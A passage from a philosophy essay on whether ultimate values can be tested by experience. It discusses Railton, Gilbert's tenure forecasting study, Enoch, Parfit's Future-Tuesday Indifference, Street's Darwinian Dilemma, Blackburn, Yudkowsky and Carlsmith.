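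Nothing that happened to the two actors shows which of them is right. They made the same failed forecast and had the same disappointing year, but Martin judges ends by how satisfying they are and Stella does not. Martin's experience tested whether fame met his standard, not whether the standard was correct.

One reply is that Martin had only ever wanted the satisfaction and had mistaken fame for an ultimate end. People do make this mistake, and it may explain many disappointed celebrities. But in that case Martin only corrected his view of a means, which premise 2 allows. If he did want fame for its own sake, his desire disappeared when he got what he wanted. It is still unclear whether he learned anything about fame's worth, because a blow on the head might also have ended his desire without teaching him anything.

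A holist would object that later experience can test the standard. Martin might spend ten years avoiding whatever feels empty, including visits to his father, who no longer recognises him. After his father dies, he might bitterly regret this and decide that some things are worth doing even though they feel empty. The experience would have changed his standard, and most people would think he had become wiser.

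But Martin had to treat his regret as a sign that he had acted badly, rather than as a passing pain that a wiser man would have ignored. Holists can fairly reply that scientists also have to decide which observations to trust. But a scientist who distrusts one thermometer can use another. If Martin doubts his regret, he can consult only other feelings and judgements about which feelings to trust. Those may be good grounds for changing his mind, but someone who accepts premise 2 need not count them as an independent check.

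His disappointment still matters. Nearly everyone cares to some extent about whether their life satisfies them, so learning that fame is dull gives them a reason to want it less. But that reason depends on their also valuing a satisfying life, and anyone arguing about ultimate ends has to ask about that value too.

### Railton on wants and interests

The American philosopher Peter Railton tried to supply a standard that does not depend on what a person currently wants. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he argued that a realist about value has to show that the facts he believes in exist whether or not anybody thinks they do, and that people can interact with those facts in a way that shapes what they think and do. Railton called the second condition feedback, by which he meant causal influence. Such influence does not have to count against a standard, because a fact can change what someone wants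 without showing that the old want was mistaken.

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

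What matters is what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, not for himself. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he might well want the ignorant Lonnie to seek some. Railton thought that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, rather than Lonnie-Plus's approval, make clear fluids good for Lonnie, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would approve. Lonnie therefore has what Railton called an objective interest in clear fluids, even while he craves milk.

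These interests can explain why one person feels better than another. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants fit his interests better than Lonnie's do. A belief that they fit would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could be certain that milk was good for him and still feel dreadful after drinking it.

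Lonnie's wants may then change, even if he never learns what was wrong. Atheist Ethicist (2016), a philosophy blog, quotes a passage from Railton in which Lonnie tries something like a local lime soda. On later trips he regularly drinks clear fluids when he feels ill and regularly feels better. Eventually he comes to want them in those circumstances and to dislike milk. The blog adds that he now wants as an end something he first wanted as a means.

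Railton has described a real influence on people's wants, but Lonnie never revises his main end in the story, feeling better. He first learns a better way to achieve it and then becomes fond of the remedy. The same kind of training can also lead people to want what harms them. A gambler who wins now and then may come to love slot machines for their own sake while they ruin him. Railton can say that this man's wants no longer match his interests, but he has to rely on what a fully informed gambler would want, because the training worked equally well in both cases.

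He applied the idea to ultimate ends. On his definition, something is intrinsically good for a person if it is in her objective interest without reference to any of her other objective interests. Martin might therefore have been mistaken about fame. If a fully informed Martin would not want the actual Martin to seek fame for its own sake, it was not intrinsically good for him, and his disappointment may have been a sign of that. Stella might be different from Martin, so that fame is good for her even though it feels empty.

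This answer gives each of them a reason that does not depend on their current opinions, which makes it the strongest of the accounts. But it does not rank their ends against each other. Railton did not expect everyone to have the same intrinsic interests, and he accepted that some people might have interests in things that others find repulsive. If Ruth and Daniel are different enough, music may be the right end for her and comfort for him.

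A sceptic can still ask why Martin should care what his informed self would want. Railton answered that people generally do care about this. Someone vividly convinced that he would not want a thing if he fully understood it would presumably count that against pursuing it. Railton admitted that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires this response and that it may be "merely psychological", but he thought a naturalistic theory of value should start from such facts about people. Someone who accepts premise 2 will agree with him about the psychology but deny that it amounts to a test.

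### How well people predict their own feelings

Railton expected that acting on one's real interests would usually bring some satisfaction. If so, people could learn about their interests from their feelings, provided those feelings are a reasonably good guide. Psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people can predict how they will feel after getting or losing something they want.

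In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues surveyed current and former faculty of the College of Liberal Arts at the University of Texas at Austin about tenure, a permanent academic post. They excluded psychologists and anyone whose tenure decision was due that year. Current assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in general at various times after getting or being denied tenure. People who had been through the decision in the previous ten years reported how happy they were in general at the time of the survey. Both groups used a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

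Replies came from 33 of the 97 current assistant professors, 47 of the 92 people who had won tenure and 20 of the 31 who had not. Their average answers were as follows.

| Time since the decision | Predicted if tenured | Reported by the tenured | Predicted if denied | Reported by the denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

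The assistant professors expected getting tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points during the first five years. The difference between people who had got tenure and people who had been denied it was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. But only seven people in the study had been denied tenure in the previous five years, and Gilbert and colleagues warned against reading much into the lack of a clear difference. The study also compared one group's forecasts with another group's experience, so it didn't check anyone's forecast against their own later experience.

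People sometimes predict their happiness accurately. In another study in the same paper, students without a partner predicted an average happiness of 5.79 six months into a relationship. Students with partners reported 5.91 if they had been together for up to six months and 5.71 if they had been together longer. Predictions about breakups were less accurate. Students who had never been through one predicted 3.89 two months afterwards, whereas those whose relationships had ended within the last two months reported 5.42.

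Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual way of asking these questions exaggerates such errors. A professor who has just imagined losing tenure may think a question about her general happiness is asking how she would feel about the loss. Someone who lost tenure four years ago may answer a general question while thinking about his children or his new job. Levine and colleagues found that predictions were much more accurate when researchers asked both groups how they felt about the event itself. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2013), in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, replied that people had also overestimated their reactions in many studies that asked both groups matching questions. The dispute makes the size of the error in the tenure study hard to judge, but there is little doubt that people sometimes make such errors.

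If the professors did overestimate how much tenure would affect their happiness, those who wanted it in order to be happy had less reason to want it than they thought. But a historian who wanted tenure so that she could spend thirty years on an unfashionable subject, not to be happy, would have no reason from this finding to doubt that goal. The study measured happiness but did not test whether happiness is the right standard for judging what we value for its own sake.

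Gilbert and colleagues thought that people recover from bad news partly because they rationalise it without noticing, as when someone jilted decides that the other person was never right for them. If they are right, it is also harder to learn from our feelings what is worth valuing for its own sake. A professor who loses tenure and soon feels fine may conclude that it was never worth wanting. But if rationalising would have made him feel fine whether or not tenure was worth wanting, he can learn very little about its worth from his good mood.

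## The view that some ultimate values are correct although no observation tests them

Many moral realists would agree that Martin's disappointment did not test whether fame is worth having. They accept premise 2 and think truths about value cause nothing, so the worth of playing Bach well has no effect on anything Ruth could see, hear or feel. They deny only that this makes her end arbitrary. People have good reasons to believe many claims that no event could test, and these realists think this is true of some claims about ultimate ends.

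Philosophers call people who hold this view non-naturalists, because they think truths about value are not the kind that scientists study. Derek Parfit was one of the best known. David Enoch calls his version robust realism. *The despair of normative realism bot* quotes his remark that it "wears its ontological commitment on its sleeve", meaning that it openly counts such truths among the things that exist.

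### The comparison with mathematics and logic

Observation can't establish that there is no largest prime number, because however many primes a computer found, the largest might still be to come. Euclid proved it with an argument that applies to any finite list of primes. Multiplying the primes on the list together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. Someone who thought she had listed every prime could therefore discover her mistake by reasoning alone.

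Logic provides a simpler case. Suppose a man accepts that the match is off if it rains and that it is raining, but refuses to conclude that the match is off. He is making a mistake, yet no observation would show him that the conclusion follows. Anyone who tried to prove him wrong with an observation would need logic to draw that conclusion from it.

However, a proof justifies a theorem only by its axioms, much as Ruth can justify refusing the job by her love of the suites. The comparison therefore depends on the axioms. For centuries mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate, which implies that, on a flat surface, exactly one line through a point outside a given line never meets that line. In the nineteenth century they found consistent geometries in which this is false. Most of them stopped asking which geometry is true as pure mathematics, and left physicists to find out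 which one fits actual space. If ultimate ends are like geometries, Ruth and Daniel have each adopted a consistent set of ends, and neither is right.

Realists compare ultimate values to a sum such as 5 + 7 = 12, which nobody regards as one option among several. Harman replied in *Ethics and observation* that arithmetic gets indirect support from the observations physicists use it to explain, while moral principles get no such support.

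Harman's reply seems wrong about what supports arithmetic. People had good reason to believe that five and seven make twelve long before physics existed, and mathematicians accept theorems about infinite sets that no physicist has used. It would be odd to call those theorems arbitrary until someone finds an application for them. But Harman could fairly say that the useful sums give us some independent reason to trust mathematical reasoning, and that we have no similar reason to trust moral reasoning.

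### Enoch's argument from deliberation

In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), Enoch conceded Harman's main point, that we do not need normative truths (truths about what people ought to do or have reason to do) to explain anything. But he argued that we need them to deliberate, and that this is as good a reason to believe in them as needing them for explanation would be.

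When Ruth was considering the post at the other hospital, she was trying to work out what she *should* do, not to predict what she would do, and it seemed to her that she could get the answer wrong. If she had become convinced that nothing counted for or against either option, she would have had no reason to keep thinking.

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument in four steps, which amount to this:

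1. If people cannot rationally give up a project, and the project requires something, they are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. People cannot rationally give up deliberating.
3. Deliberating requires irreducibly normative truths, that is, normative truths that do not consist of facts of some other kind.
4. So people are justified in believing that there are such truths.

A project requires something, in Enoch's sense, if doing without it would remove or greatly weaken whatever reason people had for the project.

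Enoch supported step 1 with a claim about how people form beliefs. Nobody can show that the senses are trustworthy without relying on them, and there are possible worlds in which they mislead everyone. But people have no other way to find out about their surroundings, and they cannot just stop trying to find out. Enoch thought this justifies them in relying on their senses. He thought the same about inferring that the best explanation of the evidence is true. Physicists came to believe in electrons this way, with no guarantee that the method leads to the truth. Enoch challenged his critics to say why physicists may believe in electrons if people who deliberate may not believe in normative truths.

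Worsnip replied that inferring the best explanation is part of explaining things, so physicists could not give up that inference and go on explaining. But inferring that whatever deliberation requires must exist is not part of deliberating. Ruth could think about her evenings, her salary and the suites without inferring that there are normative truths. So even if Enoch is right about which methods people may rely on, his claim supports the inference to electrons but not the inference to normative truths. Enoch could say that the relevant method is ordinary reasoning about what to do, which people need when they deliberate. But that reasoning takes Ruth from one claim about her reasons to another, not from her need for normative truths to their existence. McPherson and Plunkett went further and rejected Enoch's general claim about methods.

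In *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's 2011 book of the same name, Sepielli doubted that deliberating commits people to believing that there are right answers. A stick in water looks bent, but someone who knows that this is an illusion need not believe it. Similarly, there may only seem to be right answers when we deliberate. People also tend to be more confident of success while carrying out a plan than when they step back and consider it. The extra confidence is useful, because they would often give up without it, but its usefulness is no evidence that they will succeed.

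Sepielli also suggested that people may trust explanations because the world is "explanation-friendly", and that Enoch had given no reason to think it is "deliberation-friendly" as well. Enoch answered that nobody could show that the world is explanation-friendly without using the kind of inference in question. Sepielli thought Enoch's defence of that inference would face the same objection.

Step 3 is doubtful too. Ruth needs to think that she could get the answer wrong, but she could think so even if the answer depended on her own values. For example, she might think she should take the job and then realise, after a week's reflection, that she would be giving up what she cares about most. Even if all four steps succeed, they show only that some normative truths exist. Daniel deliberates as well, and neither he nor Ruth can learn from Enoch's argument which end is worth having.

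### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit tried to show that some preferences are mistaken even though they are consistent and well informed. He imagined a man who cares equally about the pain and pleasure he will feel on any future day, except that he doesn't care at all about what he will feel on future Tuesdays. On Monday he would therefore rather have an agonising operation on Tuesday than a slightly painful one on Wednesday, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes.

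Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. The man has made no mistake of the kind Hume recognised, because he knows that an operation will hurt as much on Tuesday as on any other day, and that he will be the one in pain. Parfit thought him irrational anyway, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how much agony matters. If Parfit is right, people can find a reason against an ultimate preference just by thinking about it.

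The American philosopher Sharon Street replied in a paper called *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to a critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she thought the man's irrationality looks much less obvious once we imagine him in detail, and she described two versions of him.

In one version, his preferences change at midnight. He books the operation on Monday and tries desperately to cancel it on Tuesday. He then resembles two people in conflict over one body, and we may suspect that the Monday man is wronging the Tuesday man rather than reasoning badly about his own future.

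In the other case, he does not mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street imagined a man called Indy whose bizarre evolutionary history left him with a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. It is hard to see why he should dread a Tuesday operation that will not make him suffer.

The blogger objected that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because pain no longer bothered him, so he seems to be avoiding suffering in the ordinary way. To test this, the blogger offered him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, after someone has brainwashed him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about future Tuesdays, and if he chooses the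 intense suffering, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

Street can insist that a man who chooses the intense suffering makes no mistake if the choice fits everything else he values, but most people will find that very hard to believe. The realist also has a difficulty, because in Parfit's version some of our horror comes from imagining the man on Tuesday, begging the surgeon to stop. Someone who thinks reasons depend on attitudes can count that protest against the plan the man made on Monday. To exclude the protest, the realist has to describe a man who stands by his indifference even during the operation, and then rely on our opinion of someone unlike anyone who has ever lived.

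I still find it more plausible that the man is mistaken than that he isn't. But even if he is, the example rules out very little. Neither Ruth nor Daniel makes a distinction as pointless as his, and the example gives no reason to think that either of them has the better ultimate goal.

### Street's Darwinian Dilemma

Our confidence that agony matters on Tuesdays has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that ignored some of their future injuries would probably have left fewer descendants. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used explanations of this kind to argue against realism about value in general.

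Street began by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. In nearly every culture, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their own children more than strangers and to return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those that have groomed them or shared food. Street thought that our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than fully formed moral judgements, and that these tendencies later shaped the judgements people reached by reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, which often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

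Street admitted that the details of how evolution shaped our values are speculative. Her argument requires only that its influence was large, which leaves open how wide a range of values could have survived. Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the truths about value that they think hold regardless of anyone's attitudes.

A realist may say that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to which values are correct. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by remarkable luck, and most of our values would likewise probably be mistaken. The realist may reply that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street agreed that reflection has changed those values a great deal. But people can assess one value judgement only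 by relying on others, and she thought that if selection had distorted those too, reflection could not be relied on to correct the distortion.

Suppose instead that selection led people towards the truth. Parfit suggested that it might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street called this the tracking account and argued that a rival scientific hypothesis was better. On that hypothesis, valuing works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. A mother who feels that she ought to help her crying baby will tend to do so, and so will leave more descendants, whether or not she really ought to help.

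Street preferred the rival account for three reasons. It is simpler, because it does not mention independent truths about value. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire helps an animal avoid burning to death, but nobody has explained how an animal would benefit from noticing a truth about value, which cannot physically harm it. The rival account also explains more, including our apparent errors. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if favouring the group helped them to reproduce. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken cannot say that people have it because they evolved to see the truth. Artiga (2015) argued in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account fail.

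Other realists might say that the ability to recognise what is valuable is a by-product of more basic abilities that were useful. People can do astrophysics for the same reason, although that ability did not help our ancestors have more children. Street replied by asking which basic ability produced our knowledge of value. If it had nothing to do with value, she thought, ending up with such knowledge would take as much luck as ending up with eyes by accident. If it already involved some grasp of value, the realist still has to explain how that grasp evolved.

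The comparison with eyes is unfair to a realist who thinks people learn about value by general reasoning, as they learn about prime numbers, because such reasoning needs no special organ. But reasoning about ends needs starting points, as a proof needs axioms, and Street can ask where those starting points came from.

### Starting from the goodness of survival

Street thought that a realist who gives up the tracking account can only attribute the match between our beliefs about value and the truth to chance. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agreed that realists have to explain why these beliefs are true as often as they are, but he disagreed that chance is the only explanation left. The beliefs and the truths could match because each is connected to a third thing, even if neither affects the other. Two church clocks, for example, may agree because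 the same man set them both. Enoch needed an explanation of this kind because he thinks truths about value cause nothing, and a realist cannot say that our beliefs create them.

Enoch's third factor is that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued what helped them survive. If survival is good, much of what they valued was good or led to something good. They could therefore end up with roughly the right values without detecting any truth about value.

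He did not claim that survival is the highest good or that it is always good. He also thought that the match to be explained, between our values and the correct ones, is not very close, since people get a lot wrong and can improve their values by removing inconsistencies. He admitted that selection may still favour something good only by luck, but he thought one lucky match easier to accept than a separate one for each of our values.

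Critics complain that Enoch assumes a value to defend values. Sepielli wondered what entitles Enoch to start from the claim that survival is good. Creatures with very different values could use the same reasoning. Street imagined people who had evolved like social insects and cared about their own survival only as far as it served the community. Their philosophers could assume that only serving the community makes a life worth preserving, point out that selection had favoured those who thought so, and conclude that their values were roughly right.

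Enoch's defenders can reply that people explain the reliability of eyesight in much the same way. People say that their ancestors needed to see predators, but they know about predators partly from seeing them. If we may not rely on any belief about value when explaining how such beliefs could be accurate, it is unclear why we may rely on beliefs about predators when explaining how eyesight could be accurate. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a related response, that Street's argument would also count against realism about reasons for belief.

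This is a good answer to anyone who demands a defence of values that doesn't assume any values. But people who trusted their eyes were still able to discover that the Müller-Lyer lines had fooled them, and they could have discovered much more serious errors. Someone who starts by assuming that survival is good can also find errors, such as a bias against outsiders whose survival matters too. But she is very unlikely to find that natural selection misled her about survival itself, because she has assumed that it did not.

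Some realists prefer to start from pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street pointed out that patients who have taken certain drugs sometimes report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If they are still in pain, she argued, it is no longer obvious that they have a reason to stop it. If they are not in pain, because pain has to be something a person minds, then its badness depends on an attitude. Realists can accept that dependence, because they can distinguish minding a sensation from having an opinion about it. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays will mind the agony when it comes, and realists deny that his opinion on Monday makes it matter any less.

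Neither starting point helps Ruth much. Her ancestors did not need the Bach suites to survive. If people are roughly right to value food, safety and freedom from pain, Daniel's comfortable life looks at least as good as hers. To defend what she values, Enoch would have to show that careful reasoning leads from such modest starting points to the conclusion that difficult music is valuable.

### Recent replies

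T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids the dilemma in another way. He thinks subjects such as mathematics, natural science and reasons for action each have their own standards of truth, so truths about reasons do not have to influence us as physical objects do. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that Scanlon escapes Street's original dilemma without a tracking account but faces a new version of it.

Street also criticised naturalists such as Sturgeon, who think that facts about value consist of natural facts that do have effects. She agreed that people could have evolved to notice many natural facts. But to work out *which* of them are facts about value, people have to rely on value judgements that selection has shaped. (Her argument was not aimed at Railton's account of a person's good, because on his account her good would change if her fully informed self wanted different things for her.)

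Timothy Williamson argued in *Good as Usual* (2025) that claims about value often express truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane replied in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

Suppose Ruth learned that comfort is worth more than playing well, and that she ought to sell her cello. On Clarke-Doane's view, she could accept this as a fact and still wonder whether to sell it. A realist may say that she has not really accepted it, since people who sincerely conclude that they ought to do something normally consider the question settled. But if this fact is unrelated to anything Ruth cares about, she can reasonably ask why it should settle the question for her.

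## The view that values are justified only from within other values

If a truth about value could leave Ruth unmoved because it has nothing to do with anything she cares about, it may have been a mistake to look for a standard outside her concerns. Many philosophers think it was. They say Ruth's other values can support her love of the suites or count against it, and that nobody's values ever have any other kind of support. They therefore reject premise 1, if it means that a value is arbitrary unless something outside all valuing can test it.

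### Neurath's boat and reflective equilibrium

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and they never reach a dry dock where they could start again. Neurath was thinking of science, but the comparison also applies to values. Ruth can ask whether practising makes her neglect her friends, and on another day whether her friends deserve so many of her evenings. If she questioned everything she cares about at once, she would have nothing left to judge by.

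The regress argument assumes that all of Ruth's reasons depend on the last one in the chain. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks Neurath's image of a boat rebuilt at sea rules out ultimate values, if those are foundations that nobody may question. Ruth has no further purpose in wanting to play well, but she admires patience, and she would think less of the cello if it made her unkind. Both attitudes bear on the value she places on playing well, though playing well is not a means to patience or kindness.

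John Rawls called the state people reach by making such repairs carefully "reflective equilibrium". A person moves back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, changing whichever she finds less convincing, until they fit together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses three claims that call for this treatment. Suppose Daniel accepts all three: that it would be wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

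Daniel has to give something up. He might decide that distance matters after all, and test this on a new case in which he could save a distant child by pressing a button that would ruin his suit. If he thinks he would not be free to walk away, distance alone cannot be the difference, and he must find another or stop buying suits. He may end up with a view he would have rejected at the start, so the method does more than record his opinions.

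### Street's Humean constructivism

Street aimed her Darwinian Dilemma at realists, and she thinks her own theory of what makes a value judgement true avoids the dilemma.

Her theory is a kind of constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists about value generally think there are truths about what people ought to do, and that these consist in what people would agree to under certain conditions of choice. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) preferred to define the view by the practical standpoint, which is the point of view of someone who already takes some things to be good, bad or worth doing. She thought a definition based on a procedure for reaching agreement was inadequate.

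A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), states Street's version of the view. On her account, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgements about reasons. Street called her version Humean because she thought that which judgements survive depends on what the person happens to value. Kantian constructivists, by contrast, think some conclusions about reasons follow from every such standpoint.

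To explain "withstands scrutiny", Street described someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason to get on a plane. Street thought that nobody could make all three judgements at once in full awareness. A person who seemed to do so would not really be judging that she had to get to Rome. If flying is the only way but the traveller doesn't know it, she still has a reason to fly on Street's theory, because one follows from her own values and the facts. She can therefore be wrong about her reasons even though they depend only on her values and the facts.

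Street claimed that she had assumed nothing about which things are valuable and had only described what valuing is. The handout challenges this with an example. Suppose Ruth's mother judges that Ruth must marry a certain dentist, and Ruth can do so only by moving to Leeds. Her mother's judgement implies that Ruth has a reason to move, but it plainly doesn't follow that Ruth actually has one. So if a traveller's own judgements do give her reasons, some further assumption must explain why her judgements count and her mother's don't. Street replied that we are asking about the traveller's reasons, and that a person is in an important sense identical with what she most deeply values. That may be right, but it is a claim about where reasons come from, and someone could deny it while fully understanding what valuing is.

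This view has more trouble with values that conflict. The handout describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat the bowl of chilli in front of her and to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street's solution is to follow the deeper judgement, where depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is among her other judgements. Beth therefore should not eat the chilli.

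This gives the right answer for Beth, but how deep a value runs is a poor guide to how good it is. Imagine a man whose contempt for foreigners has shaped his friendships, his politics and his choice of where to live. One evening he feels a faint, unfamiliar pity for a refugee at his door. The contempt is deeper by Street's measure, so he has more reason to shut the door unless his other values favour the refugee. Street could say that most people like him also care about fairness or about not being cruel, and that these values may run deeper than he realises, but her theory can't guarantee this.

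Maclure defends a version of Humean constructivism and wants it to give more weight to the shared history in which people develop morality together. He also adds an element of coherentism to answer critics who worry that such a theory cannot treat moral judgements as true or false. The man at the door would at least encounter other people's objections through a shared history, but he would also have learned much of his contempt from it.

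### Blackburn on asking whether a value is right

Blackburn starts from the idea that moral judgements express attitudes and tries to show that people who make them may still speak of truth and error. He calls this quasi-realism. His favourite test case is whether kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Blackburn treats this as an ordinary moral question, although it looks like a question about a moral fact outside all human attitudes. He imagines such a world, finds that he condemns the kicking because the dogs suffer, and answers yes. People's approval does nothing to reduce that suffering.

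Ruth is in the same position when she asks whether she is right to care so much about the suites. She thinks about the music and the people she disappoints by staying in, so she is using some of her values to judge another. Blackburn thinks there is no further question for her to ask from outside all her values.

Street objected that if quasi-realists allow things to be wrong whatever anyone thinks, they face her dilemma too, because making badly mistaken values more coherent would not correct them. Blackburn replied by considering values one at a time. He is confident that happiness is better than misery and that sympathy is good, so if evolution led him to value them, it led him to the truth in those cases. He doesn't assume that everything evolution produced is good, since he is not proud of every sentiment he inherited. He also pointed out that Street accepts that people can discover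 by reflection that they were mistaken, so she too needs to explain how something could be wrong even if people think it isn't.

Blackburn is surely right about how people ask whether a value is correct. Nobody decides whether cruelty is wrong by first trying to stop minding it. But the villagers who condemn a left-handed handshake can use his method as easily as Sturgeon's test, and he and the villagers can each sincerely say that the other is mistaken.

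### Yudkowsky on examining a mind with itself

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more general version of this view in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He was writing mainly about belief, and asked what happens when someone demands a reason for every reason. People believe the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. If asked why the future should resemble the past, they can say only that this assumption has worked before.

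Yudkowsky conceded that evidence is no use to someone with no starting assumptions. He imagined drawing nine balls from an urn, of which three are red and six are white, and asked how likely the next ball is to be red. One person thinks that the urn's maker chose a number at random between 0 and 1 and made it the chance of red on every draw. Another thinks that the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones. From the same nine balls they should reach different answers:

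$$\frac{3+1}{9+2}=\frac{4}{11} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10-3}{20-9}=\frac{7}{11}$$

Starting assumptions can also be terrible. Yudkowsky described creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that its past failures make it more likely to work next time.

He thought people should keep examining even their most basic ways of reasoning, rather than accept some assumption and stop asking questions. They have to use the minds they already have, because they have nothing else to use. If a principle does badly under their own examination, they should change it and then re-examine everything with the improved principles.

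Yudkowsky tried to explain why this view doesn't permit arguing in a circle, though it may seem to. Suppose a sheet of paper reads, "Everything on this sheet is true," and below that, "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." The sheet supports itself, but it would be a miracle if someone could learn the mass of an atom that way. By contrast, when people examine their trust in experience, they can plausibly explain how their minds came to match the world. Natural selection would soon have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever usually happens.

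Yudkowsky's test works much less well for ultimate ends. He asked whether most possible minds, generated at random and left to become coherent, would be wrong, and replied that natural selection did not generate ours at random. A creature that reasoned badly enough about predators would die. But Ruth and Daniel are both alive, and nobody has a similar account of people dying because they valued the wrong kind of leisure. The two people with the urn can also settle their disagreement by drawing more balls, since an eleventh red ball would show that the one who believed there were ten was wrong. Ruth and Daniel may never settle theirs, however many more evenings of music and comfort they have.

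### Many coherent systems

All these philosophers face the objection that very different sets of values can be coherent, as Ruth's and Daniel's are. Allan Gibbard imagined a much worse case, a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts and is perfectly consistent. Street accepted that this man would have no reason to stop, although everyone else would have excellent reasons to stop him. She stressed that he would bear little resemblance to any real human being, because real people's values are never so tidy.

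Most people will think that the agony of Caligula's victims gives him a reason to stop, whatever he cares about. Blackburn can agree, because he makes that judgement from within his own values, not Caligula's. He can't offer an argument that would move Caligula, but neither can the realist, since Caligula might accept that torture is objectively wrong and carry on.

The objection also raises a problem about truth. Quine thought ethics has to make do with truth as coherence. If a claim were true whenever it fitted some coherent set of values, "Mastery is worth more than comfort" would be true because it fits Ruth's, and its denial would be true because it fits Daniel's. A defender can avoid this contradiction by saying the claim is true for Ruth and false for Daniel, but then Ruth and Daniel no longer seem to disagree. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*, Dorsey (2006) worked out a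 formal definition of truth as coherence, which some philosophers had doubted was possible, and argued that accepting it would not make moral inquiry absurd in principle or in practice. But any such definition has to specify which set of commitments a true claim must cohere with, and Ruth and Daniel would each propose their own.

Carlsmith asks why someone who thinks there are no independent truths about value should bother to make her values coherent. A scientist who fits a smooth curve to untidy data hopes to get closer to the facts. If there are no facts about value, this person could do whatever seems right in each case, even if her choices are inconsistent. Reflection might also lead her to any values at all. If her values are correct because she would reach them by reflecting, then filling the world with bricks would be correct too if reflection led her to do it.

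She might say that she just likes being consistent. Carlsmith finds this answer too weak. If consistency is one preference among many, she has to weigh it against saving lives or keeping her friends, and it is hard to see why consistency should win. The answer also misdescribes outright contradiction, because nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, however little they care about consistency.

A more popular answer relies on the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone where she began but with less money. Carlsmith's example comes from population ethics. In world A, a few billion people have wonderful lives. World A+ contains the same people, slightly better off, and a vast number of others whose lives are barely worth living. World Z has as many people as A+ and more total happiness, shared more equally, but every life is barely worth living. Many people think A+ is better than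 A, Z is better than A+, and A is far better than Z. Someone with these preferences might pay a dollar to move from A to A+, another to move to Z, and a third to return to A.

Carlsmith doubts that the threat of losing three dollars for nothing gives her much reason to change, even though the loss looks foolish. Few people ever meet such a sequence of offers, and someone who saw one coming could choose a world in advance and stick to it. More importantly, to become coherent she would have to give up one of three comparisons she really does care about, and she may care about each of them more than about a few dollars.

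Carlsmith also gives a more abstract example, without payments. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another an even chance of oranges or grapes. She should prefer the first, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But she should also prefer the second, because oranges beat pears and grapes beat apples. This is more worrying than losing a dollar, because her preferences support contradictory conclusions about a single choice. She could still disregard the contradiction and take either ticket.

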